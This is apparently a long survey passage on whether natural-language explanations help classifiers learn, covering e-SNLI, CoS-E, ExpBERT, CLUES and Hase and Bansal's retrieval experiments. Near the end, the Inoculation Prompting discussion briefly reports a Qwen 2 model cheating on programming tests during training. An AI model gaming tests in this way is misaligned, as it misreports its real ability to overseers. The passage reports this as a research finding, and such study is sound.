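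CoS-E is much smaller. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected explanations for 7,610 training and 950 development questions from a multiple-choice test of common sense. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A worker wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Version 1.0 of the test has three options per question, and the harder version 1.11 has five.

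Many CoS-E explanations make no sense. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) cite a question about what you fill with ink to print, where the answer is "printer" and the explanation is "health complications". They asked crowd workers whether explanations in samples of 100 supported their labels. The majority accepted 78% for e-SNLI but only 16% for the five-option version of CoS-E. Hase and colleagues used the older version of CoS-E because they found that about a fifth of the explanations in the newer one came from a small set of duplicates unrelated to the questions.

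In both collections, workers explained labels they hadn't chosen. Some may not have agreed with a label, or may have seen no better reason for it than that it had been assigned.

### Two orders of training

Camburu and colleagues tried two designs. In "predict and explain", a network converts the premise and hypothesis into lists of numbers, u and v, and a classifier predicts the label from u, v, their difference and their product. A text generator starts from the same numbers and the label, and learns to write the worker's explanation. Training minimises

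L = αL_label + (1 − α)L_explanation,

where L_label is the usual loss on the label, L_explanation is the loss on the words of the explanation, and α sets the balance. The researchers chose α = 0.6 because it gave the best validation accuracy. This uses explanations as targets. The classifier picks the label before the generator writes anything, so the explanations can only help indirectly, by improving u and v during training. They did not improve accuracy, which was 83.96% with explanations and 84.01% without.

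In "explain then predict", one network generates an explanation and another predicts the label from that explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.7%, but the researchers judged 64% of a sample of explanations correct, compared with 35% for "predict and explain".

Rajani and colleagues also generated explanations first, by training the language model GPT to write CoS-E explanations. But their second model, BERT, received the question as well as GPT's output and each option. In a separate experiment, BERT received the workers' explanations during training but none during testing.

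| Accuracy (%) | Version 1.0, development questions | Version 1.11, test questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without explanations | 63.8 | 56.7 |
| Workers' explanations, in training only | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT's explanations, in training and testing | 72.6 | 55.7 |

The gain from the workers' explanations on version 1.0 was 16 questions out of 950, which could easily be chance. The gain from GPT's explanations was too large to be chance, but it became a small loss on version 1.11. Hase and colleagues also found no gain when they tried a similar pair of models, GPT-2 and BERT, on version 1.0. The pair scored 63.2%, and BERT alone scored 67.9%. Even if the original gain is real, it may have come from GPT's own knowledge rather than the workers' reasons.

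### How an explanation leaks its label

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is that a man of the cloth puts a black substance on another man's forehead, and the hypothesis is that the men are at church. The label is "neutral", meaning the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. The worker's explanation is "You can not infer they are at church." Workers write "can not infer" when the label is neutral, so a classifier that sees only the explanation can predict the label correctly from that phrase alone.

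Some explanations don't reveal the label. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" explains equally well why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". But most e-SNLI explanations do reveal the label, like the one about the church, so the leakage rate is about 97%.

This helps make sense of "explain then predict". The second network can predict the label by recognising phrases like "can not infer". The first network generates those phrases, so it in effect determines the label, and most of the errors must come from it.

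The explanations in CoS-E also leak answers. When Rajani and colleagues gave BERT the workers' explanations during both training and testing, accuracy rose to 89.8%. With only the explanations that shared no word with any answer option, accuracy was 67.6%, less than four points above BERT without explanations.

Hase and colleagues devised a way to measure how much explanations help a model beyond leaking the answer. They split the examples by whether a model could guess the answer from the explanation alone. Within each group, they subtracted the model's accuracy given only the question from its accuracy given both the question and the explanation, then averaged the two differences to get a score. Workers' explanations scored 4.3 points on e-SNLI and 14.7 on CoS-E. The e-SNLI score ranged from 1.7 to 5.3 over three training runs, while the CoS-E score was more stable. So a model given a CoS-E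 explanation can get something from it besides the answer. These scores don't show whether training on such explanations improves a model that doesn't receive them at test time.

### Stronger models, still no gain

Narang and colleagues trained T5 to write the label followed by the reason, as in "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". They then removed most of the explanations from the training data and kept all the labels. Accuracy stayed roughly the same on both CoS-E and e-SNLI even with only 100 explanations, down from about half a million in e-SNLI.

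The model did learn to write explanations. Raters accepted 90% of its explanations on e-SNLI, a higher share than they accepted from the workers. Evidently a model can learn to give good reasons for labels without getting better at choosing the labels.

Hase and colleagues compared four ways of using explanations in a smaller version of T5. To save time, they used a tenth of the e-SNLI training data.

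| Use of explanations | e-SNLI accuracy (%) | CoS-E accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 68.8 |
| One model learns to predict and to explain | 88.4 | 69.3 |
| The same, but it sees the label when explaining | 88.0 | 69.0 |
| One model explains, another predicts | 87.7 | 66.7 |
| One model argues for every answer, another chooses | 87.7 | 68.8 |

None of the differences from the first row is statistically significant. With all the e-SNLI training data, the model without explanations scored 91.0%, and the two versions that learned both tasks scored 91.1% and 91.2%.

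Hase and colleagues suggest that models may pick up the leaked label and neglect the rest of the explanation. A simpler possibility is that T5 had already learned from the labels most of what it could learn from the explanations. Explaining one label helps a learner with 30 examples a lot, but probably helps one with 549,339 much less.

### ExpBERT: explanations as questions about every input

Murty, Koh and Liang (2020), in *ExpBERT*, avoid label leakage by using the same list of explanations for every input. They wrote the explanations themselves after looking at 50 training examples for each label. They wrote 40 explanations for the spouse task, including several ways of saying that two people are married. ExpBERT can also use a sentence about a honeymoon, which BabbleLabble's parser could not have turned into a rule.

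ExpBERT starts with a version of BERT that has learned from MNLI to judge whether one sentence entails another. For each input sentence x and explanation e_j, it puts the two names into the explanation and treats x as the premise and e_j as the hypothesis. BERT's output is a list of 768 numbers, I(x, e_j), which reflects how the two sentences are related. ExpBERT joins the lists for all n explanations:

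v(x) = [I(x, e_1), I(x, e_2), …, I(x, e_n)].

With 40 explanations, this gives 30,720 numbers. A small neural network learns from labelled examples which of these numbers matter. The network also receives u(x), a similar list that compares the sentence with a description of each possible label. BERT doesn't change during this training.

| F1 | Spouse | Disease | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations, u(x) only | 52.9 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
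| Same explanations, through BabbleLabble's parser | 53.6 | 49.1 | – |
| BabbleLabble's explanations, through its parser | 58.3 | 49.7 | – |
| ExpBERT with random words in the explanations | 56.4 | 49.6 | – |
| ExpBERT | 63.5 | 52.4 | 67.9 |

The random words account for about a third of the gain on the spouse task and none of it on the disease task. The rest depends on the explanations' content, so this is much better evidence that content matters than anything from e-SNLI or CoS-E. The variety of the explanations also mattered. Ten paraphrases of "married" raised the spouse score by 2.3 points, and the remaining 30 explanations, on subjects such as children, engagements and signs that two people are not a couple, added 8.3 more.

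ExpBERT also needed fewer labels. On TACRED, with 128 explanations and 23,000 labelled sentences, it performed as well as a model trained on 68,000 labelled sentences without explanations. Murty and colleagues say that the spouse task needed 20 times less data, but their figures, about 2,000 labelled sentences instead of 22,000, work out to 11 times less. That is still a large reduction for 40 explanations that took a minute or less each.

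These results are less general than they look. The explanations came from researchers who knew how the system worked, not from crowd workers, and the baseline was weak because it could not fine-tune BERT. On TACRED, though, ExpBERT scored 1.5 points higher than a larger BERT that another group had fully fine-tuned on the task.

### CLUES: explanations without labels

*CLUES* (Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava, 2022) tests whether a model can learn a new task from explanations alone. The benchmark has 36 real and 144 synthetic tasks, all of which involve classifying the rows of a table. For most of the real tasks, crowd workers studied 15 or 16 labelled rows and wrote at least two explanations. The researchers wrote the explanations for nine small tasks taken from Wikipedia, and a program generated those for the synthetic tasks. The explanations describe whole categories, like the statements about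 email in Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell's work.

Simply adding the explanations to the input did not help RoBERTa on new tasks, so Menon and colleagues built ExEnt, which treats the row as a premise and each explanation as a hypothesis. A version of RoBERTa trained on MNLI scores each pair for entailment, contradiction and neutral. The label that the explanation mentions gets the entailment score, the other labels share the contradiction score, and all the labels share the neutral score. If the explanation says that a label does not apply, ExEnt swaps the entailment and contradiction scores. It then averages the results over all the explanations and converts the averages into probabilities.

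One CLUES task is to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. A row in the table describes a mushroom with a pungent odour and a smooth stalk above the ring, which is in fact poisonous. One explanation is "Mushrooms with pungent or foul odors are poisonous", and another is that a mushroom is "mostly edible" if the stalk above the ring is smooth. The row fits both. Suppose that each pair gets 3 for entailment, −1 for contradiction and 1 for neutral. The neutral score adds half a point to each label:

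| Explanation | Poisonous | Edible |
|---|---|---|
| Pungent odour, so poisonous | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Smooth stalk, so mostly edible | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With these invented scores, ExEnt would give each label a probability of 50%. A person would notice the word "mostly" and avoid the mushroom. ExEnt has no separate step for handling such words, although about half of the real explanations contain one. On synthetic tasks with words like "usually", it did no better than a model without explanations.

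*LaSQuE* (Ghosh, Menon and Srivastava, 2022) fixes this by giving each such word a strength p between 0 and 1. The label mentioned in the explanation gets p times the entailment score plus (1 − p) times the contradiction score, and the other labels get the same sum with the two weights swapped. If "mostly" has a strength of 0.7, the second explanation gives 2.3 to edible and 0.7 to poisonous. The averages become 2.1 for poisonous and 0.9 for edible, and the probability of "poisonous" rises to 77%. LaSQuE learns the strengths during training, and its best version beat ExEnt by an average of 5.2 percentage points on the synthetic tasks.

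Menon and colleagues trained ExEnt on 20 of the real tasks and tested it on the other 16 without giving it any labels. They report that it generalised "up to 18% better" than a model without explanations. This is a relative gain, and the absolute accuracies are poor. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Multiple Teachers for Test-Time Adaptation of Language-Guided Classifiers*, ran ExEnt on six of the 16 tasks and got an average accuracy of 35.6%. At that level, a relative gain of 18% is about five percentage points. Four of the six tasks have only two possible answers, and ExEnt scored between 32% and 49% on them, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

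People who were given the best worker's explanations scored about 70% on the test tasks. The comparison with ExEnt isn't exact, because the people saw several rows from each task and could refine their understanding as they went, while ExEnt had every worker's explanations. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that ExEnt failed to use a good deal of the information in the explanations.

### Whose explanations help

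CLUES is unusual in testing explanations on people before giving them to a model. The workers who wrote the explanations, whom Menon and colleagues call teachers, scored 64% on new rows. Other workers, the students, relied only on the explanations and scored 55%. Some of the best teachers were almost perfect, but on many tasks their students did far worse, so knowing how to classify the rows was not enough to explain how to do it. On most tasks, students given the worst teacher's explanations did little better than guessing.

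It is hard to tell whether an explanation is good. In the study by Hase and colleagues, students' ratings of an explanation's usefulness were almost unrelated to its length. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, so a researcher who kept only the top-rated explanations might end up with little more than another set of labels. Similarity to other people's explanations is no better a guide. Camburu and colleagues compared workers' explanations of the same pair using BLEU, which measures overlap in wording on a scale of 0 to 100. The workers scored 22.5 against each other, and the "predict and explain" model, most of whose explanations were wrong, scored 22.4. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers usually resort to comparing 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

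Bad explanations can lower the accuracy of a model that relies on them. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 CoS-E explanations to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% the model reached without explanations. One defence is to give some explanations more weight than others. Wei and colleagues treated each CLUES explanation as a labelling function and estimated its accuracy from its agreement with the others, much as BabbleLabble does. This raised ExEnt's average from 35.6% to 38.9%.

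Hartmann and Sonntag discuss a more direct test of quality, proposed by Pruthi and colleagues, which compares a model trained with the explanations to one trained without them. But a poor result may mean either that the explanation is uninformative or that the model can't use it. Hartmann and Sonntag would prefer a measure that doesn't depend on a model, so that researchers could tell annotators in advance what to write. They also found almost no studies that compared methods or types of explanation under the same conditions. The e-SNLI, ExpBERT and CLUES experiments differ in who wrote the explanations, how many labels the model had and how it used the text, so it is impossible to tell which of these factors caused their results to differ.

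### What a benchmark score can miss

The null result on e-SNLI is stronger than the one on CoS-E. Hase and colleagues' margin of error on CoS-E is about three percentage points, so they could have missed a gain of one or two points. On e-SNLI the margin is about 0.6 points, so any undetected gain in accuracy is probably small.

However, accuracy on SNLI is a doubtful measure of understanding. Earlier researchers had found that a network could get 67% of the labels right from the hypothesis alone, partly because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" mostly appear in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained a network that saw only the hypothesis to write explanations, and only about 7 of the first 100 were correct, although a similar network got 66 of the labels right. A classifier could therefore start relying on better reasons instead of spurious features without its SNLI score changing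 much.

Tests on other data are more likely to detect such a change. Camburu and colleagues tested their "predict and explain" model on two other collections of sentence pairs without further training. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 53.5% on one and from 57.0% to 57.2% on the other, which is within the variation between training runs. They also used the model's sentence representations, the numbers it computes for each sentence, as input to classifiers for ten other tasks. Compared with a model trained on labels alone, the "predict and explain" model was significantly better on four tasks and worse on one, though the differences were small. A model that learned to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead of the explanation was significantly worse on six tasks and better on two. The explanations therefore improved the representations more than just any extra text would have, even though they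 didn't improve accuracy on SNLI.

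## Controlled tests of when explanations help a classifier

When explanations fail to improve a classifier on real data, it is hard to tell why. The explanations may be poor, the model may already have learned what they contain, or it may be unable to use them. To separate these possibilities, Hase and Bansal built an artificial task in which a program generates both the examples and the explanations, so they could vary one property at a time. They then tried the same method on three datasets with explanations written by crowd workers.

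### A counting task with hidden rules

Each example is a sequence of 20 whole numbers, and the classifier must label it 1 or 0. One of the sequences begins

962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40, 99, 67, 50,

and the other 11 numbers are two 27s, seven 17s, a 53 and a 54.

The label depends on whether one number occurs more often than another, but the two numbers to compare vary from sequence to sequence. The first number, 962, is the index. Each index has its own explanation, in this case (962, 80, 40, 17, 27), which consists of the index followed by two pairs of numbers. The second number in the sequence, the indicator, determines which pair to compare. An indicator of 1 selects the first pair, 80 and 40, and an indicator of 2 would select the second, 17 and 27.

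Here the indicator is 1 and the sequence contains two 80s and one 40, so the label is 1. If it had more 40s than 80s, the label would be 0. In a shorter version of the paper, Hase and Bansal explain in English that the sequence has label 1 "because it contains more 80's than 40's". The 17s and 27s don't need to be counted.

The 17s and 27s are a distractor. The 17s outnumber the 27s, so a classifier that compared them by mistake would still label this sequence correctly. Comparing them gives the correct label in only half of the sequences.

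A row of numbers explains why the sequence has its label, although it is not free text. It also avoids label leakage, because it lists what to count but not the counts.

The training set has 5,000 sequences and 500 indices, so ten sequences share each explanation. The test set has 50,000 new sequences with the same indices. A classifier could learn the task from labels alone by memorising which pairs belong to which index. With only a few indices, the language model RoBERTa did as well from labels alone as it did with explanations. With 500 indices, its accuracy from labels alone was as low as 62.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

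### Looking up old explanations

Hase and Bansal's system retrieves explanations that came with training examples and takes them as input along with the new example, so nobody has to explain the test examples.

A retriever converts the new example x and every stored explanation e into lists of numbers, f(x) and f(e). It gives each explanation a probability that grows with the similarity of the two lists:

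p(e|x) ∝ exp(f(e) · f(x)).

It then takes the most probable explanations and divides them into k sets of C explanations each, in order of probability. The main experiment used six sets of six. The probability of a set E depends on the sum of its members' similarities:

p(E|x) ∝ exp(Σ f(e) · f(x)), summing over every e in E.

The classifier reads x together with one set at a time and gives each label a probability, p(y|x,E). The final prediction adds up the results, weighted by the probabilities of the sets:

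p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,E) p(E|x), summing over the k sets.

Suppose there are only two sets. The retriever gives a probability of 0.9 to a set with the right explanation, and after reading it the classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.95. The other set gets 0.1 and doesn't help, so the classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.5. The final probability of label 1 is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905. Since the formula includes the retriever's probabilities, training can also improve the retriever by raising the probability of sets that lead the classifier to the correct label.

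The system never retrieves an example's own explanation, even in training. In collections like e-SNLI, that explanation usually reveals the label, so the classifier could learn to copy the answer. A classifier that relied on such explanations in training would also have to do without them at test time, because test examples have none. An earlier system by Zhou and colleagues could retrieve an example's own explanation during training.

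With retrieval, accuracy on the counting task rose above 98%, about 37 points higher than without explanations. Training on ten times as many sequences without explanations raised accuracy only to 87.1%. Training the retriever contributed about seven points of the gain, and the trained retriever did as well as one that always chose explanations with the matching index. But when Hase and Bansal removed the index from the sequences, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%, because the retriever could no longer match explanations to sequences.

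This is a very large gain, but the test was easy. Every test sequence had a familiar index, so ten copies of the right explanation were always available. In a harder experiment, each training sequence had its own index and the test sequences had new ones, so the retriever could at best find an explanation for a similar index. When similar indices had similar pairs, so that 962 and 963 might both require comparing numbers near 80 and 40, retrieval added 7.6 points. When the pairs were random, it still added 4.3 points, so the similarity may account for only about three of the 7.6 points. This experiment is closer to the kind of transfer an overseer would want, since the reason someone gave for an old case rarely applies exactly to a new one.

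Hase and Bansal also tested the system with imperfect explanations. In one version, they randomly shifted each number in the pairs by up to 2. In another, they split each explanation in half, so that some sequences with index 962 came with (80, 0, 17, 0) and others with (0, 40, 0, 27). The system still scored above 90%, which means it could combine several partial explanations. On the split explanations, it scored 4.6 points higher when it processed them together than when it processed each one separately and averaged the results.

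### The right numbers and the wrong rule

Hase and Bansal found that, with a perfect retriever, explanations worked better when they included the distractor, though one would expect leaving it out to make them easier to use. Accuracy was above 99% when the explanations listed both pairs, but stayed near 75% when they listed only the pair that determined the label, such as 80 and 40.

The figure of 75% is a clue to what went wrong. Suppose the classifier predicts 1 whenever either comparison points to 1, so that more 80s than 40s is enough, and so is more 17s than 27s. In half of the test sequences the two comparisons agree, and the prediction is always right. In the other half exactly one of them points to 1, so the classifier always predicts 1 and is right half the time. Its accuracy is

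0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Hase and Bansal think the classifier probably learned this shortcut, but other shortcuts would give the same score. For example, a classifier that chose one of the two pairs at random would also be right whenever the comparisons agreed and half the time when they didn't. Whichever shortcut it learned, the classifier seems to have identified the four important numbers in a sequence, presumably because they occur unusually often, without using the explanation to choose between the pairs.

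A person would probably take "80, 40" to mean the numbers to count, but for the classifier it was just two more numbers at the end of a list, and adding one 80 and one 40 doesn't change which is more common. Hase and Bansal warn that people anthropomorphise a model when they assume it interprets an explanation as they do. More training data might have helped. In a related experiment, Hase and Bansal added 5 to every number in the full explanations, so that 80 and 40 became 85 and 45. The classifier struggled with few training examples but learned to correct for the shift when it had more.

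Hase and Bansal then changed the training data so that the two comparisons always agreed, which made the distractor a spurious feature that correlated perfectly with the label. Accuracy stayed near 75% even with the full explanations. The classifier could not learn what the indicator meant, because both pairs always gave the same label. As long as the correlation was less than perfect, the full explanations still worked well.

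This result is discouraging for an overseer who hopes to use explanations to rule out a spurious feature, because explanations worked in this experiment only when some of the labels already distinguished the intended rule from its rival. However, game-playing agents that learned to predict explanations rather than read them did follow the explained feature when the rewards fitted several rules equally well.

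### No gain from crowd workers' explanations

Hase and Bansal next applied retrieval to e-SNLI, SemEval and TACRED. For e-SNLI they had an explanation for each of the 549,367 training examples. They had only 203 explanations for SemEval and 169 for TACRED, all collected by Wang and colleagues for NExT. The last column below gives the change in accuracy with its 95% confidence interval.

| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy without explanations (%) | Accuracy with retrieval (%) | Difference (points) |
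|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5,000 | 84.83 | 85.04 | 0.21 ± 1.00 |
| e-SNLI | 10,000 | 85.52 | 86.03 | 0.51 ± 0.98 |
| e-SNLI | 50,000 | 87.90 | 87.55 | −0.35 ± 0.92 |
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.06 | 91.41 | 0.35 ± 0.79 |
| SemEval | 5,000 | 75.21 | 75.73 | 0.52 ± 2.29 |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 76.94 | 76.91 | −0.03 ± 2.24 |
| TACRED | 5,000 | 84.24 | 84.51 | 0.28 ± 0.81 |
| TACRED | 10,000 | 85.51 | 86.14 | 0.63 ± 0.78 |
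| TACRED | 68,124 | 88.29 | 88.59 | 0.30 ± 0.71 |

All nine intervals include zero. The average difference is about a quarter of a point, so there may be a small benefit, and the SemEval intervals are wide enough to include a gain of two points. But all nine rule out a gain close to the one on the counting task. Extra labels were more useful. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 training examples on TACRED raised accuracy by about 1.3 points without any explanations.

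The same TACRED explanations had helped NExT a lot, but only about as much as 2,500 labels would have. Hase and Bansal's smallest TACRED training set already had 5,000 labels, so their classifier may have had little left to learn from the explanations.

For e-SNLI, another reason may be that RoBERTa already knew much of what the explanations said. Given a premise about a baby playing with a guitar and the hypothesis "A blonde baby", one worker explained, "Not all babies are blonde." Another worker wrote, "Not all girls have blonde hair," about a different pair. The reasoning is the same in both, and a retriever could easily match them, but RoBERTa probably didn't need to read either sentence to learn that hair colour varies.

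A classifier could rely less on spurious features without its SNLI score changing, because the same shortcuts work in the training and test data. In the counting task, Hase and Bansal removed the correlation from the test set, so a classifier that relied on the wrong pair scored lower.

### Six conditions for success

From the counting experiments, Hase and Bansal drew up six conditions that they think must hold for retrieved explanations to help.

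| Condition | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can infer something useful from the explanation that it can't infer as well from the input alone | Varying the number of indices and adding retrieval | Labels were enough with few indices; with 500, explanations added about 37 points |
| An easily computed feature links examples to explanations | Removing the index | Accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7% |
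| Explanations of some examples are relevant to others | Testing on familiar indices, then on new ones | Gains of about 37 points for familiar indices, and 7.6 or 4.3 for new ones |
| The classifier can work out how to interpret the explanations | Using noisy or split explanations, or only the pair that determines the label | Above 90% with noisy or split explanations, about 75% with the single pair |
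| The classifier is fairly good before the retriever starts to learn | Training both from the beginning | Training failed |
| The retriever is fairly good before the classifier starts to learn | Adding noise to the retriever, or replacing it with an ordinary RoBERTa | The retriever often failed to learn |

The last two conditions reflect a circular problem. The retriever learns only from how well the classifier does with the explanations it finds, and the classifier can learn to use explanations only if the retriever finds good ones. Hase and Bansal got around this by training the classifier alone at first and by starting the retriever from Sentence-RoBERTa, a model that other researchers had trained to compare the meanings of sentences. An ordinary RoBERTa retrieved explanations no better than a network with random parameters.

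Hase and Bansal suggest that at least one condition fails on each of the three real datasets, but they don't know which. The examples about hair colour suggest that the explanations may not add anything new. The TACRED explanations could also fail because they are hard to interpret. A typical one requires "'s husband" to occur between two names that are at most five words apart. BabbleLabble and NExT converted such sentences into rules, whereas RoBERTa had to learn from the labels how to use them.

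The artificial task lets researchers separate such causes. With a perfect retriever, accuracy on the split explanations rose to 98%, so the trained retriever's lower score was due to the explanations it found. On the noisy explanations, accuracy was only about 92% even with a perfect retriever, so most of the remaining errors came from using the explanations. Separating the causes is much harder on realistic tasks. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) used a language model to classify the failures of systems that store and look up text. Its labels matched those of human annotators 85% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether a system had failed to find the right information or failed to use it, a distinction that human judges also often found unclear.

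The counting task can't show how often people's explanations meet the six conditions. Hase and Bansal compare the index to the topic of a question, and the explanation to a fact that the model is missing, but they admit that one could dispute how the task corresponds to real data. The pairs are arbitrary, so RoBERTa couldn't have learned from pretraining that index 962 goes with 80 and 40. This makes the explanations more useful than most real ones. They are also harder to interpret, because RoBERTa's pretraining data included a great deal of English but presumably nothing in this format. The task could therefore exaggerate both the 37-point gain and the failure at 75%. Hase and Bansal recommend it as a test for new methods, and a method that can't use complete and correct explanations is unlikely to work with crowd workers' sentences.

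### Do stronger models still need explanations?

In 2021, Hase and Bansal predicted that models would need explanations less as they stored more knowledge. They also predicted that models would become better at interpreting explanations, so that a good set of explanations would greatly improve performance on some tasks. These predictions are compatible because even a model that uses explanations well can gain nothing from one that contains no new information.

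Work on mathematics supports the prediction that models will need less help. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) put worked solutions to other problems, usually eight, into the prompt. These are closer to demonstrations than to explanations of labels. They helped very small models and older ones such as LLaMA2-7B, but generally not stronger models such as Qwen2.5-72B. Solutions written by more capable models rarely changed this. Replacing half the words in the solutions with "XXX" hardly reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, so it can't have been relying much on their content.

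Cheng and colleagues also found that some of the apparent benefit of worked solutions came from a scoring error. A common evaluation program took the last number in a response as the answer, even when the model had boxed its answer earlier. Worked solutions taught models to finish with the answer. Once the researchers corrected the scoring, models without worked solutions usually did at least as well.

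*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) compared small and large models on 840 examples from e-SNLI, each given with an explanation at test time. The small classifiers, such as BERT, had been trained on examples with explanations, but the large language models had not.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Small trained classifiers | Large untrained models |
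|---|---|---|
| Explanations by language models | +8 to +19 | −7 to −16 |
| Explanations by crowd workers | about +29 | about +15 |

The crowd workers' explanations usually give away the label, while Dhaini and colleagues told the language models not to reveal or hint at it, so these results don't show that people explain better than models. The losses in the right-hand column may mean that large models don't need another model's reasoning, but they could also come from the format. The researchers added each explanation to the end of the hypothesis, and a model that hadn't trained on this format might have treated the explanation as part of the claim to be judged.

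Models need text that contains information they lack. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,899 tasks that depend on material models were unlikely to have seen, such as the legal system of a fictional country. Experts wrote or adapted this material, which is mostly rules, manuals and data rather than explanations of labels, but it plays the same role as the hidden pairs in the counting task. A model tested without the material solved less than 1% of the tasks. Ten models tested with it solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

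Dou and colleagues conclude that models are still poor at learning from what they read, and report that many errors came from ignoring the material. But the scoring makes the results look worse than they are. According to the research group Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a model gets credit for a task only if its response meets every criterion. Tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. The scores also date from February 2026, and newer models may do considerably better.

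Current models have also made retrieval easier. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), a language model saves guidelines from earlier feedback in text files. Before a new task, it reads the file names and opens the files that seem relevant. A name such as "chaos_cinema_critique_rubric.txt" serves as the index, and the model can already interpret it, so nobody has to train a retriever. In one example, the score rose from 0 to 9.2 out of 10 after a single round of feedback. The initial zero suggests that the model couldn't infer the grading criteria on its own, and stored feedback should be most useful in such cases.

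*Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations in a prompt helped only large models, which gave early support to the prediction that models would interpret explanations better. It is less clear whether better interpretation solves the problem of spurious features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. One prompt warned them about misleading features and asked them to describe any they saw before answering. GPT-4o's accuracy on images with such features rose from 42.9% to 58.1%, still below its accuracy of close to 80% on images without them. The warning was general, so the model still had to work out which features were misleading.

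More specific text can do better, at least during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all other reviews scored 2 or less. The test data had the opposite pattern. Training on this data normally taught the model to favour ambiance. The researchers then added an instruction to the training prompts that told the model to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance, and left it out at test time. With the best version of the instruction, the model kept most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost. They hypothesise that a model trained to favour ambiance on request is less likely to learn to do so without being asked. The content of the instruction mattered, because instructions that named an irrelevant feature,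 such as shoe size, worked much worse.

These were instructions written by researchers, not explanations of individual labels, and someone had to identify the spurious feature first. Even so, they worked when a feature perfectly separated high scores from low ones in training, a situation much like the one where Hase and Bansal's explanations failed. One difference is that Llama 3 could understand the instructions from the start. Instructions that raised its ambiance scores more before training also tended to work better during training (correlation 0.90). In another experiment, however, instructions to cheat on programming tests reduced later cheating by a version of Qwen 2 that hadn't followed any of them before training. That model may have learned during the same training what the instructions meant, much as RoBERTa learned to correct for the shifted numbers.

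## Tests with scrambled and irrelevant explanations

The instructions about shoe size in Wichers and colleagues' experiment were a control explanation that had the same form as the useful instructions but irrelevant content. Researchers need such controls because adding any text to the training data changes several things at once.

When a model learns to produce an explanation along with a label, training usually averages the loss over every token (a word or part of a word). If the label is one token and the explanation is 50, the label supplies only one of the 51 terms in that average. This can slow down overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones, but any other 50 tokens might have the same effect.

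Extra text also makes the output longer, which can affect the scoring. Cheng and colleagues' worked solutions seemed to help partly because models learned from them to put the answer last, where the scoring program looked for it.

A language model also does computation for each token, so text between a question and its answer lets it do more computation before answering. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), adding 50 meaningless counting tokens there raised the accuracy of Kimi, an open-weight model, from 27.3% to 35.6% on a task called two-fact addition. Filler before the question didn't help. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice tests from inserting characters such as spaces, full stops or dashes, though larger models gained less.

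### Four versions of the same training data

To separate these causes from the effect of meaning, researchers can train the same model four times: with labels only, with random words added, with shuffled explanations and with real ones. The total gain then splits into three parts:

real − none = (random − none) + (shuffled − random) + (real − shuffled).

The first part is the effect of extra text of a certain length, the second is the effect of the explanations' vocabulary and style, and the third is the effect of the information each explanation gives about its own example.

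Researchers can shuffle the words within each explanation, which destroys the grammar but keeps clues such as "husband". They can also swap whole explanations between examples, so that each example gets a grammatical explanation written for another. If the two examples have the same label, the swapped explanation can still reveal it. If they have different labels, the explanation may contradict the correct label and make the model worse, which makes real explanations look more useful than they are.

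### How much random words can do

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Vivswan Shah and colleagues at Amazon used most of this design. They trained Mistral-7B to rate replies in conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. Language models wrote all the explanations and supplied the training scores. Three models each answered four versions of the prompt, which produced 12 scores and 12 explanations. The researchers averaged the scores, and one of the models merged the explanations.

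The test loss was lower with explanations in all 18 comparisons, one for each pairing of six collections of conversations with three qualities to rate. The loss also stayed stable with explanations, whereas without them it often began to rise after the first pass through the training data, a sign of overfitting.

For naturalness, Shah and colleagues also replaced the explanations with random words. The errors below are averages over seven test sets, measured after one pass through a mixture of the six collections.

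| Text added to the scores | Mean squared error | Share of the gain from real explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 | – |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 21% |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 | 45% |
| Random words from explanations of the same score | 0.0150 | 53% |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 | 100% |

Words drawn at random from all the explanations produced almost half of the gain. These words have no connection to the conversation that the model is rating, so that part of the gain can't have come from learning why a particular reply deserved its score. Drawing words only from explanations of the same score can leak the score, but it added little. Both kinds of random text were less useful when common words were drawn more often.

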